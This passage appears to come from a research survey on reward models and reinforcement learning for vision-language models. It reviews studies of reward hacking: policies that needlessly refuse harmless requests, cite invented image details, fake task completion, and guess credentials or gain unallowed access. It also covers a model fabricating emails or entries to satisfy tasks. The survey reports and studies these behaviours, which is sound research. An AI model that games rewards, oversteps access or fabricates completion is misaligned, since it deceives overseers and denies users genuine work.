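The same answer appears on both sides, so its length and style give the policy no advantage. If the policy raises the answer's probability by the same factor for both images, the bracket is zero and the loss stays at 0.69. The damaged image is a random crop of less than 20 per cent of the original. This worked better than substituting an unrelated picture, which the policy could too easily tell apart from the original.

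Ordinary DPO can also widen the gap while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. A third term, −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen))), counters this by penalising any fall in the chosen answer's probability below its starting value.

Ordinary DPO reduced the share of Bunny's MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination from 58 to 56 per cent, and mDPO reduced it to 42 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the image pairs, since removing them raised the rate to 53 per cent, while removing the third term raised it only to 48. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, ordinary DPO raised the rate from 57 to 65 per cent, while mDPO lowered it to 54. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, where its score rose from 1.50 out of 6 under ordinary DPO to 4.17 under mDPO. This would be expected if the policy had begun to check the question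 against the image, although each category of the benchmark has only about a dozen questions.

Some of the reduction may come from the models saying less. On another benchmark, Bunny went from mentioning 75.6 per cent of the objects in an image to 67.4 per cent, though LLaVA-1.5 showed no such drop. The image pairs are also a fairly easy test, because a policy could pass much of it by detecting that a picture is a tight crop, without learning to count oysters or read a sign.

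### Borrowing preferences from text

Text can teach a reward model useful preferences as well as shortcuts. Comparisons of text-only answers are plentiful, and much of what makes an answer good, such as sound reasoning or a sensible refusal, doesn't depend on a picture. Several developers have therefore used text data to make up for the shortage of comparisons with images. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a visual reward model in three phases with the help of text preferences. They selected the text data with a method based on optimal transport, which measures how far one set of examples lies from another. With LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, the reward model consistently outperformed conventional ones.

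The Chinese company Skywork AI trained Skywork-VL Reward in the opposite order, starting with image comparisons and adding text-only ones in a second stage (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-VL Reward*). The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. People and GPT-4o labelled the comparisons, which numbered about 190,000, and about 70 per cent of them included images. Where a chosen answer scored poorly, or barely beat the rejected one, the developers had GPT-4o write a new chosen answer. This makes GPT-4o's style more common among the chosen answers, and a reward model could learn to recognise that style.

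It is even possible to add text preferences without any training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, combined a vision-language model with a text-only reward model derived from the same language model. In one of their methods, each merged weight is

base + λ · (vision-language − base) + λ · (reward − base)

so the changes from both kinds of training add up. The merged model keeps the vision encoder of the first parent and the scoring layer of the second. The best version, which first discarded part of each change and rescaled the rest, scored 59.7 per cent on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for image tasks. Its parents scored 42.9 and 38.9 per cent.

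This study also repeated its tests without images. Accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 59.7 to 44.5 per cent, so the merged model was using the picture. When it chose among eight answers to questions about text in photographs, its choice was right 58.8 per cent of the time with the image and 36.2 per cent without it. A random pick was right 48.2 per cent of the time. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level problems, removing the image made no difference or helped slightly. A reward model may therefore benefit from the image on only some tasks.

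### Scores on current benchmarks

Two benchmarks have become standard for testing reward models on questions about images. VL-RewardBench has 1,250 examples covering general questions, hallucination and reasoning. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 expert-labelled pairs in six areas. The best judge models scored 72 per cent on it at launch. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent.

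| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.8 | 71.5 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 82.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1 | not reported |
| Omni-RewardModel-BT | 76.3 | about 72 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 |
| BaseReward, two models combined | 84.4 | 73.6 |

Scores differ widely between categories, which the overall figures don't show. Omni-RewardModel-BT, from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), scored 89.3 per cent on hallucination but only 50.8 per cent on general questions, which is no better than guessing. Its training data included RLAIF-V, a collection of AI-labelled comparisons aimed at hallucination. *BaseReward* found that training on this dataset alone brought a reward model to 92.4 per cent on hallucination, while text-only datasets left it at around 60. Comparisons with images evidently teach something that text preferences do not.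 But given the POVID results, we can't tell from a high score after training on similar data whether the reward model checks the image or recognises how invented details tend to read.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the safety scores on Multimodal RewardBench as an artefact of answer length. The results in *BaseReward* are consistent with this, since the same 7-billion-parameter model scored anywhere from 38.2 to 97.7 per cent on safety, depending on its training dataset. The benchmark is also too small to separate close competitors. The reward model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* clearly beat GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench, by 6.6 points, but confirming its margin on Multimodal RewardBench would take 13 times as many pairs.

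Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), is harder. Three of its four tasks concern generated or edited images. The fourth tests reasoning about images, and some of its rejected answers reach the right result through faulty steps. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge model, scoring 76.3 per cent across all four tasks and 79.5 per cent on reasoning. GPT-5 averaged 72.2 per cent and GPT-4o 59.7 per cent, while people exceeded 90 per cent. UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on preferences, scored 55.1 per cent on the reasoning pairs with text-only answers, only 1.4 points above the model it started from.

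The benchmark also showed that every judge favoured reasoning answers that included a sketch or a marked-up picture. GPT-5 was right 88.2 per cent of the time when the better answer contained an image and 38.9 per cent of the time when it was plain text. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 points. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by attaching pictures, whether or not they helped.

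Jin and colleagues tested whether a reward model can apply a criterion stated in words, such as "suitable for a general audience". Their benchmark has 3,725 human-labelled pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, and it allows ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall with 66.5 per cent, and no model exceeded 64 per cent on questions about images. The models' scores on text and image questions had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers take this as a sign that judging ability carries over from one kind of input to the other, but it could equally mean that many of the image questions can be judged largely from the text.

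### Does a higher benchmark score give a better policy?

A judge model's benchmark score usually predicts how well it chooses among finished answers. Hu and colleagues had seven judge models each pick the best of eight answers, and the quality of the picks correlated with the judges' benchmark scores at above 0.8 on every task. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32 to 45 per cent. For text-only reward models, Malik and colleagues (2026) report in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use. They examined training with PPO as well as selection. Selection is a mild test, however, because choosing among eight answers puts far less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does.

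*BaseReward* used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a 3-billion-parameter policy twice, once with its own reward model and once with R1-Reward. R1-Reward leads by more than nine points on Multimodal RewardBench, yet the policy trained with BaseReward did better on seven of nine measures. The policy trained with R1-Reward did slightly better on a general multiple-choice test and on visual mathematics. Most of the differences were about a point or less. BaseReward leads by ten points on VL-RewardBench, so that benchmark would have predicted the better policy. With only two reward models and such small margins, this is weak evidence in favour of VL-RewardBench, but it does show that a large lead on Multimodal RewardBench does not guarantee a better policy.

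The same experiment compared BaseReward's preference reward with an automatic check for the correct answer. On visual mathematics, training with BaseReward alone lowered the policy's score from 61.8 to 60.9 per cent, while the automatic check raised it to 63.1. On open-ended conversation, BaseReward improved the score and the check lowered it. A combined reward gave the full reward for a matching answer and otherwise used BaseReward's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. It did best on both, with 64.3 per cent in mathematics, even though a wrong answer that BaseReward scored highly could still receive almost as much reward as a right one.

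## How do vision-language models earn reward without doing the task?

A vision-language policy can raise its score by writing longer answers, as LLaVA-RLHF's did. Most rewards also check the picture badly or not at all, and a policy can exploit that. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* by training policies on deliberately flawed rewards and having a much larger model judge the results. Their rewards were fixed rules, plus a judge model in one test, and none came from human preferences.

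### Rewards with known flaws

The policies were versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the tests used safety questions, in which the policy sees an image and a request and must either answer or refuse. A larger Qwen model rated the risk of each request and wrote a reference response. The ratings were used to sort the requests into harmless, risky and ambiguous ones. Each policy was fine-tuned on about 2,400 of these examples with supervised learning. It was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, either on 649 harmless and risky requests or on a larger set that included 260 ambiguous ones. A second, smaller test used questions about charts.

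The three main rewards use increasing amounts of information:

- R1, the outcome-only reward, looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" to decide whether the policy refused, and compares this with the risk label. It uses neither the image nor the reference response.
- R2, the answer-aware reward, adds up to 3 points for words that the response shares with the reference.
- R3, the evidence-aware reward, adds a check on what the response says about the image.

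R1 and R2 give these points for refusing or answering:

| Request | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

R2 halves its points and then adds 3 × √c, where c is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. All three rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word, so a 100-word answer loses one point.

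Under R1, if a request has probability p of being risky, refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 on average and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing earns more whenever p is above one third. In the main training set, 36 per cent of the requests are risky, so a policy that ignored both the picture and the request would earn slightly more by refusing everything than by answering everything. The length penalty increases this advantage, since refusals are short.

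### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

Yao and colleagues sort the resulting behaviour into three kinds of hack. In decision hacking, the policy makes the wrong choice because that choice earns a higher reward. Under R1, this usually means refusing a harmless request, such as an ordinary question about a photograph.

In evidence hacking, the policy mentions visual details without basing its response on them. In one example, it answers a question about a chart correctly but supports the answer with details that the chart doesn't contain. In another, it refuses a request and mentions knives in the picture without considering what the user wants.

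In reward-form hacking, the policy settles on a template that scores well whatever the input. The researchers provoked this with a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted 1 point for an ordinary answer. One response can combine several kinds of hack, such as a needless refusal that follows a template and names an object from the picture.

### Did training create the failures?

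A trained policy may give bad responses that it would also have given before reinforcement learning. To find out what training had changed, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B as the evaluator. It received the image, request, risk label and reference response, and classified the policy's response as a hack or not. Correct refusals of risky requests did not count as hacks.

The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of the trained policy's responses that the evaluator classifies as hacks. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share, but only among requests where the trained policy's response gets a higher training reward than the supervised model's.

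Suppose the reward rose on 60 of 100 requests, and 30 of those 60 responses are hacks. The NRFR is 50 per cent. If 10 of the other 40 responses are also hacks, the RHR is 40 per cent. Hacks are then more common among the responses whose reward rose with training. If training had only left old weaknesses in place, there would be no particular reason for this difference, so an NRFR above the RHR suggests that training created some of the failures.

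The NRFR was higher than the RHR under both R1 and R2, at 2 billion and at 32 billion parameters. But the measure doesn't account for whether the supervised model's response to the same request was already a hack. The reward might have risen only because a long, needless refusal became a short one. In a separate comparison, the evaluator scored the old and new responses side by side from 0 to 10. For the smallest policy under R1, the average score fell by 0.98 points while the training reward rose. The two results together make it likely that many of the failures were new.

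The result was similar but milder on the chart questions. When the reward checked only the answer's format, training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1.

### Checking the answer

Hacking was less common with larger models and when the reward compared the response with a reference. The table shows results as percentages for harmless and risky requests. The last column is the share of responses that scored lower than the supervised model's.

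| Parameters | RHR under R1 | RHR under R2 | RHR under R3 (keywords) | Worse than before under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 | 40.0 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 35.3 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 41.7 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 | 26.4 |

Even at 32 billion parameters, training with R1 made 54.9 per cent of responses worse than before reinforcement learning, three times the share that the evaluator labelled as hacks. The length penalty may explain part of the difference. R1 gives no credit for content, so a correct answer receives a higher reward as it gets shorter, while the evaluator was told to score informative, specific responses higher.

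R2 raised the average score at every size, but only by 0.01 to 0.48 points, and at least a quarter of the responses still got worse.

The benefit of checking the answer is probably somewhat overstated. R2 also changed the points for refusing, so comparing it with R1 doesn't isolate the effect of the reference. The evaluator also saw a reference response for each test request, written by the same model that wrote the training references. A policy that had learned to sound like those references could get better ratings without relying more on the image, which R2 doesn't take into account.

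Adding ambiguous requests to both the training and the test data made hacking more common. Under R1, the rate rose from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent for the smallest policy. The researchers attribute the increase to the reward design and doubt that the difficulty of the requests explains it. That fits R1, which gives 1.5 points more for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it. But R2 favours answering such requests, and the hacking rate under R2 still rose by 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points. Difficulty probably plays some part, and the evaluator may also be less reliable on borderline cases.

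The policies, the references and the evaluator all come from the Qwen family, so it's unclear how well the rates would carry over to other models. The researchers also warn that the evaluator's biases may affect the rates, since they had no large-scale human labelling to compare its judgements with.

### When checking the evidence makes things worse

R3 was meant to close the remaining gap by checking the image. For each training image, a Qwen model listed the visible objects, people, attributes and actions, 19 on average. The reward gave credit for using words on this list and penalized content words that were in neither the list nor the reference. This raised the hacking rate 2.2 to 3.4 points above that of R2 at every model size. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing, since a policy can earn the credit by naming objects without using them in its reasoning.

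The deduction may also be to blame. It penalizes a true detail in unexpected words the same way as an invented one, and it can outweigh the credit. A response with half of its content words outside both sources loses 0.8 points, while naming everything on the list earns at most 0.75. The experiment did not test the credit and the deduction separately.

On the chart questions, the researchers replaced the word lists with a judge model, which decided whether the image supported the response's claims. Here, adding the visual check lowered hacking from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable.

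This is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The keyword verifier was used only on safety questions and the judge model only on charts, so the task changed along with the verifier. Chart questions usually have definite answers, while safety questions often require judging what the user intends. The judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, also measured the hacking rate, so the chart policy was trained partly on scores from the model used to evaluate it.

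The differences are small too. The safety test had 320 requests, so the 2.2-point increase for the smallest policy represents about seven responses. In *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026), which compared two rewards for teaching models to click on screen elements, single-run differences of about 1.4 points reversed when training was repeated with another random seed. The keyword result is better supported because it recurs at four model sizes, while the chart result is a single difference of 1.5 points.

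Replacing keywords with a judge model doesn't guarantee a reliable check. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model watched an agent attempt the Assemble-Nut assembly task and reported whether it had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, and the agent learned to create the situations that produced this error.

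### Three algorithms under an exploitable reward

To compare algorithms, Yao and colleagues used the reward that favours one exact refusal sentence. A response containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1 point, the full sentence earned 5, and anything else lost 1. Responses longer than 15 words lost additional points. The reward did not depend on whether a request was risky, so a policy could get the highest score by refusing every request.

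Across policies of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate was between 48 and 53 per cent with GRPO and between 67 and 68 per cent with RLOO. With DAPO it fell as the policy grew, from 67.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 48.5 at 4 billion and 45.5 at 8 billion. Responses to harmless requests were affected most, and in the largest RLOO policy 86.1 per cent of them were worse than before.

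The researchers' explanation is that GRPO dilutes an extreme reward by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while RLOO passes it on in full. The arithmetic partly supports this. Ignoring the length penalty, if one response in a group of eight (the size used in these runs) contains the exact sentence and the other seven are ordinary answers, its advantage is +2.65 under GRPO and +6 under RLOO. If the best response instead contains "sorry" but not the exact sentence, its advantage is still +2.65 under GRPO but only +2 under RLOO. Compared with RLOO, GRPO therefore reinforces the exact sentence less and a near match more.

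DAPO fits the explanation less well, because it normalises rewards in the same way as GRPO but produced about as much hacking as RLOO at 2 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to its separate clipping limits, but their appendix lists a single clipping range of 0.2, without the higher upper limit that normally distinguishes DAPO. If the run used only that range, the main known difference from GRPO is that DAPO weights every token equally, which gives long answers more influence on each update than short refusals. The study did not test whether this weighting affects hacking.

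GRPO may also have looked safer because it learned more slowly. Among the smallest policies, RLOO reached a high reward first, then DAPO, then GRPO. The policy that maximizes this reward is itself a hack, so a slower algorithm will have learned less of it at any fixed stopping point. Comparing the algorithms at equal training reward would help show whether GRPO resists hacking or just takes longer to get there. RLOO's nearly constant hacking rate may be the highest the test allows. Once a policy refuses everything, only its refusals of harmless requests count as hacks, and these make up a fixed share of the test. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward is unreliable, but the experiment mainly supports watching for hacks and stopping early.

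### Listing every object in the picture

Reward hacking also occurs with verifiable rewards that were not deliberately designed to be hackable. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to find objects in images. The model received a list of descriptions, some of which matched nothing in the image, and had to draw a box around each described object that was present. The reward was mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection score that depends on how many of the real objects the boxes cover and how many of the boxes are correct.

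The standard scoring program ignored any category absent from the image, so boxes for absent objects were not penalized. The policy learned to report every category it was asked about. It also produced duplicate boxes with identical coordinates. Its outputs grew much longer, particularly in runs without a KL penalty.

The fix was to multiply the score by the ratio of real objects to predicted boxes, capped at 1. A policy that drew 12 boxes for three objects would receive only a quarter of its original reward. In the table, COCO is a set of everyday photographs. Models were always tested on all 80 COCO categories, so false detections counted against them. OVDEval is a harder test that uses detailed descriptions.

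| Training | COCO score | COCO precision | OVDEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 14.2 | 56.1 | 25.5 |
| mAP as the reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 31.0 |

Training with plain mAP as the reward left the policy worse than the untrained model. A simpler version of the score gave nearly the same result. With the penalty, the policy improved on both tests and began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes. This evidence is stronger in one respect than that from the safety experiments, because both tests compare the boxes with human-labelled objects and don't depend on a judge model.

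Policies can also exploit box size. Wang and colleagues describe policies that shrank a box to a single pixel or stretched it over the whole image to score more hits without locating anything. The training reward for GUI-G1, a model that finds buttons and other elements on a screen, includes a penalty on box size to prevent this.

### Hacking on a computer screen

Policies that operate a computer through its screen can also exploit the way a task ends. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a policy to navigate between screens by clicking and let it declare the task complete at any time. Early in training, its reward rose quickly while its action sequences became much shorter, because it was declaring completion too soon. Restricting the policy mostly to clicks solved the problem, and its reward then rose more gradually, along with real progress. The restriction removed the opportunity to hack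 but did not make the reward better at detecting a finished task, and an agent in ordinary use still has to decide when to stop.

It is difficult to tell from screenshots whether a task has been completed. Checking only the final screen can miss earlier mistakes. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that checking every screenshot uses so much memory that developers often reduce the resolution, which can hide a small but decisive detail. The paper instead trains a reward model on videos of whole attempts and has it locate the first failure. Examples of failure are scarce because public recordings of computer use mostly show successful attempts.

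Commercial developers have met the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use training environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related hacking then appeared in computer-use environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from later runs. The spread is the most worrying part, because fixing one reward may not remove what the model has already learned from it.

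An earlier Anthropic system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of such tendencies outside training. Researchers edited computer environments so that the model could not complete the task as the user had asked. If the task was to forward an email that didn't exist, for example, the model was supposed to tell the user, and writing a new email to forward counted as a hack. When asked to tag a missing entry in an issue tracker, the model sometimes created the entry first. It hacked less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and instructions against hacking reduced the rate further.

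During training, the same model sometimes gained access it wasn't supposed to have, for instance by reaching a command line from a restricted graphical interface. An automated review flagged this in about 0.2 per cent of training episodes of all types.

Some faulty rewards on screen tasks don't lead to hacking. Many developers reward a click for landing inside the box around the correct element, although a click outside the box may do the right thing and a click inside it may not. *Right Click, Wrong Box* compared this reward with one based on what the click did. After three training runs with each reward, average accuracy on four tests differed by less than a quarter of a point. The errors in the box reward apparently averaged out like random noise.

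If a verifier's errors are random, they can also be corrected for. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used a vision-language model to judge success from the final screenshot, and adjusted the reward for the judge's errors before training with PPO. For example, if a judge passes 90 per cent of successful attempts, 20 per cent of failed ones and 55 per cent of all attempts, the true success rate is 50 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

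The calculation depends on the judge's error rates staying the same during training. That was not a safe assumption in the Assemble-Nut experiment, because the agent was learning to produce the failures that the judge misclassified as successes. A developer using such a correction would have to keep measuring those rates on the agent's newest attempts.

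## Does reward training teach a model to look at the image?

A policy can also earn its reward by answering correctly and still get no better at reading images. Its score on a visual benchmark may rise because it has become better at algebra, at guessing from the wording of a question or at presenting its answer. Several research groups have separated these causes by withholding the images during training. They used verifiable rewards, sometimes with a bonus for the right format.

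### Training without pictures

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 1,288 geometry problems under four conditions: with the real diagrams, with captions in their place, with no images, or with plain grey canvases. The untrained model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested every version on 601 new problems. The table shows each version's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and how much of the gain from real diagrams it achieved.

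| Trained with | Tested with real diagrams | Tested with grey canvases | Share of the real-diagram gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 9.0 | – |
| Real diagrams | 41.3 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Captions | 34.6 | 11.4 | 72 |
| No image | 31.2 | 10.5 | 57 |
| Grey canvases | 29.9 | 10.4 | 52 |

With one run per condition, training a 7-billion-parameter model on grey canvases achieved 78 per cent of the gain from training on real images (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 92 per cent).

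The policies trained without diagrams still needed them at test. A geometry problem requires reading the diagram and then working out the answer, and the model could already do some of the reading before this training. Training on grey canvases can improve the second step. When the real diagrams return, the policy combines its existing reading ability with better calculation, but without them it has no numbers to calculate with. Checking whether a policy learned from images therefore requires a matched training run without them, because removing images at test only shows whether the policy uses them.

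The model could still earn some reward from grey canvases, because some problems give enough information in words or have answers that are easy to guess. GRPO magnifies these rare successes, because the only correct answer in a group gets a large advantage. Learning to state an answer clearly may account for some of the gain, but not all of it. On the 497 problems where the untrained model already gave an answer that the program could extract, training on grey canvases still achieved 51 per cent of the gain.

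Other groups have found the same thing. In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), training without usable images improved results in physics, and on two other benchmarks it sometimes matched the best gain from normal training. The effect shrank as the researchers deleted text from the training questions, which means much of it came from clues in the wording. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains even when each training question was paired with a random, mismatched image. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a policy kept nearly 94 per cent of its performance without usable images.

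### Losing the ability to find a point

Ye and colleagues built tests from pairs of images to see which visual skills had changed. Both images in a pair come with the same question but differ in one fact that changes the correct answer. The policy scores only if it gets both right, so one that ignores the image and always gives the same answer scores zero.

In one test, the policy has to read the value at a marked location on a plot. Geometry training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on this test by 14.3 percentage points with real diagrams and by 13.8 with grey canvases. In a second test, the question names an unmarked point, so the policy has to find the point before it can read the coordinate. Training with real diagrams raised the smaller model's score on this test by 1.8 percentage points, which was within the margin the researchers had set in advance for no meaningful change,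 and training with grey canvases lowered it by 2.8. The larger model did learn a little from the diagrams. Its score on the second test rose by 3.5 percentage points with real diagrams, while the 1.2-point rise with grey canvases could have been chance.

Longer training made the smaller model worse at finding points. Ye and colleagues did two 400-step runs with real diagrams throughout, and this time they also trained the image encoder. The table shows accuracy in per cent for both runs.

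| Step | Geometry benchmark | Finding named points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 and 42.8 | 47.7 and 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 and 49.6 | 45.0 and 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 and 44.9 | 44.0 and 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 and 45.3 | 40.7 and 41.3 |

A developer who tracked only the benchmark score would see a large gain and miss the loss of grounding. The score also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers.

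Besides having a trainable encoder, these runs differed from the earlier ones in length, reward code and their use of unfiltered training problems, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the loss. The benchmark score also fell after step 200, which suggests that general overtraining contributed.

Some of the errors are too consistent to be random. In the shorter experiment, each of the three policies trained on grey canvases failed between 45 and 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and they failed mostly the same ones. Within those shared pairs, all three policies got 40 images wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. In 14 cases they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. Policies trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so the grey canvases were not the cause.

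### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues concluded that the reward was sound but that the policy could earn it by answering the questions without using the image. They therefore kept the reward and changed the task.

One of their scenes is a plot of eight labelled points. The question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. A second version moves only K8, to (6, −1), and keeps the question word for word the same. K8 is still the lowest point, but the answer is now 6. A policy that has learned to answer −1 gets only the first version right, and it cannot distinguish the two versions from the text. Because the question never names K8, the policy also has to find the lowest point before it can read the x-coordinate.

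Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change something irrelevant, so the answer should stay the same. Half of the 2,880 training prompts asked for a coordinate, and half asked which labelled point fitted the description.

A task that needs the image also has to be learnable. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, a group of five answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

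1 − p^5 − (1 − p)^5

If the model's success rate p is 0.5, a group has a 94 per cent chance of containing both right and wrong answers. Without images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on these questions was 0.003, which lowers that chance to 1.5 per cent. Almost every group would then give all its answers the same reward for correctness. With images, the untrained model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to most of the questions.

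The researchers trained this model on scenes with 8 or 12 points and tested it on scenes with 20. Its accuracy at finding and reading the target rose from 42.5 to 74.0 per cent after 30 steps and to 87.5 per cent after 100. Replacing the test images with grey canvases reduced accuracy to zero. Across four pairs of 30-step runs, training with real images raised accuracy by 32 percentage points on average, while training on grey canvases lowered it by 3.

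The grey-canvas result is limited evidence on its own, because a policy that almost never earns the reward has little to learn from. Another comparison avoids this problem by keeping the images and adding captions, from which a policy could often read the answer. Policies trained with captions earned nearly the full reward but gained only 12.0 points on the new scenes when tested with images alone, compared with 32.3 for policies trained with the same random seeds but no captions. Rewarding the same correct answers therefore improved visual skill less when captions made the answers easier to find.

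The improvement carried over to an older test of finding named points, where accuracy rose from 76.8 to 94.8 per cent. The gain was only 3 to 5 percentage points on the test of reading marked values, which uses another style of plot. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works on photographs, where it is much harder to change one fact and keep everything else fixed.

Training only on these scenes also harmed other abilities. The researchers mixed the scenes with questions from ViRL39K, a public collection of visual reasoning problems, and trained one model on each mixture for 30 steps. The table shows percentage accuracy on 20-point scenes and on held-out ViRL39K questions.

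| Share of constructed scenes in training | Finding the target | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 50.9 |
| None | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| One third | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| Two thirds | 74.0 | 52.2 |
| All | 80.0 | 41.9 |

A one-third share produced most of the visual gain and kept ordinary accuracy at its starting level, but it eliminated most of the improvement from ordinary training.

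### The more favourable case of Kimi K2.5

Kimi Team reports more encouraging results from visual reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning on text alone, Kimi K2.5 sometimes ignored images. The team then rewarded correct results on three kinds of task: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science and mathematics problems filtered to keep those that required the image. Accuracy on four visual benchmarks kept rising as the team used more computation for this training.

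Scores also rose on tests without images. Besides the gains on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond described earlier, K2.5's score on LongBench v2, a test that uses long documents, rose from 56.7 to 58.9 per cent. Kimi Team suggests that visual training made the model more confident on questions that require extracting structured information, such as counting. These gains led the developers to mix text and image tasks in later training.

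The two sets of findings may be compatible. Kimi Team chose tasks that need the image, which is close to the remedy that Ye and colleagues tested. K2.5's initial training, on about 15 trillion tokens, also mixed images and text throughout, so the model may already have had visual skills that reinforcement learning only needed to bring out. The gains on text benchmarks cannot come from better vision, so visual training must also improve something more general, as the grey-canvas runs showed.

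Filtering training data for questions that need an image does not guarantee that a model learns to use the image. *SeePhys Pro* found that models improved when trained without usable images, even on data it described as requiring vision. A model that fails a question without its picture before training may still learn, from thousands of such questions, which answers are common and which methods tend to work.

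A second training run could separate these effects, which a comparison of K2.5 before and after training cannot. It would use the same questions, reward and number of steps but replace the images with grey canvases, and the developers would then test both versions with real images. If the second run matched the first run's text gains but not its visual gains, the visual gains would have come from the images and the text gains from general practice. Testing both versions on image pairs at several points during training would show whether grounding was also falling behind as the average score rose.

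### Rewarding perception directly

Other researchers keep the ordinary questions and add a reward for reading the image correctly. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO greatly reduced a model's reasoning errors on a visual mathematics test but left its perception errors almost unchanged. Their method, PEARL, has GPT-4.1 write a checklist of simple visual questions for each training problem, such as how many objects there are or what a label says. The model being trained answers the checklist five times, and a program marks the answers.

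PEARL trains the policy on the main problem only if its average mark on the checklist is above zero. It then multiplies each answer's advantage by that mark or by 0.5, whichever is lower. The checklist answers also earn their own reward. The requirement is lenient because, with four questions on the checklist, one correct answer out of 20 is enough to meet it, although the advantage then shrinks to a twentieth. Because of the 0.5 cap, a policy that misreads half the details gets the same weight as one that reads them all.

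For Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 40.1 per cent before training, 44.2 with GRPO and 47.9 with PEARL. Most of PEARL's advantage over GRPO seems to come from training on the visual questions, because accuracy was only 44.8 per cent when the researchers kept the gate but gave no reward for the checklist. A longer checklist drawn from detailed image descriptions reached only 45.5 per cent, so questions tied to the problem were more useful than wider coverage of the picture. With the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1 per cent, while PEARL raised it to 63.5.

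PEARL tests perception separately from the solution, so a policy can pass the checklist and still not use the image content in its solution. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) connects the two more closely. The policy first describes the image, then reasons and answers. In a second pass, the same model receives the question and the description but not the image. The description earns a reward if the model reaches the correct answer, so the method needs no outside judge.

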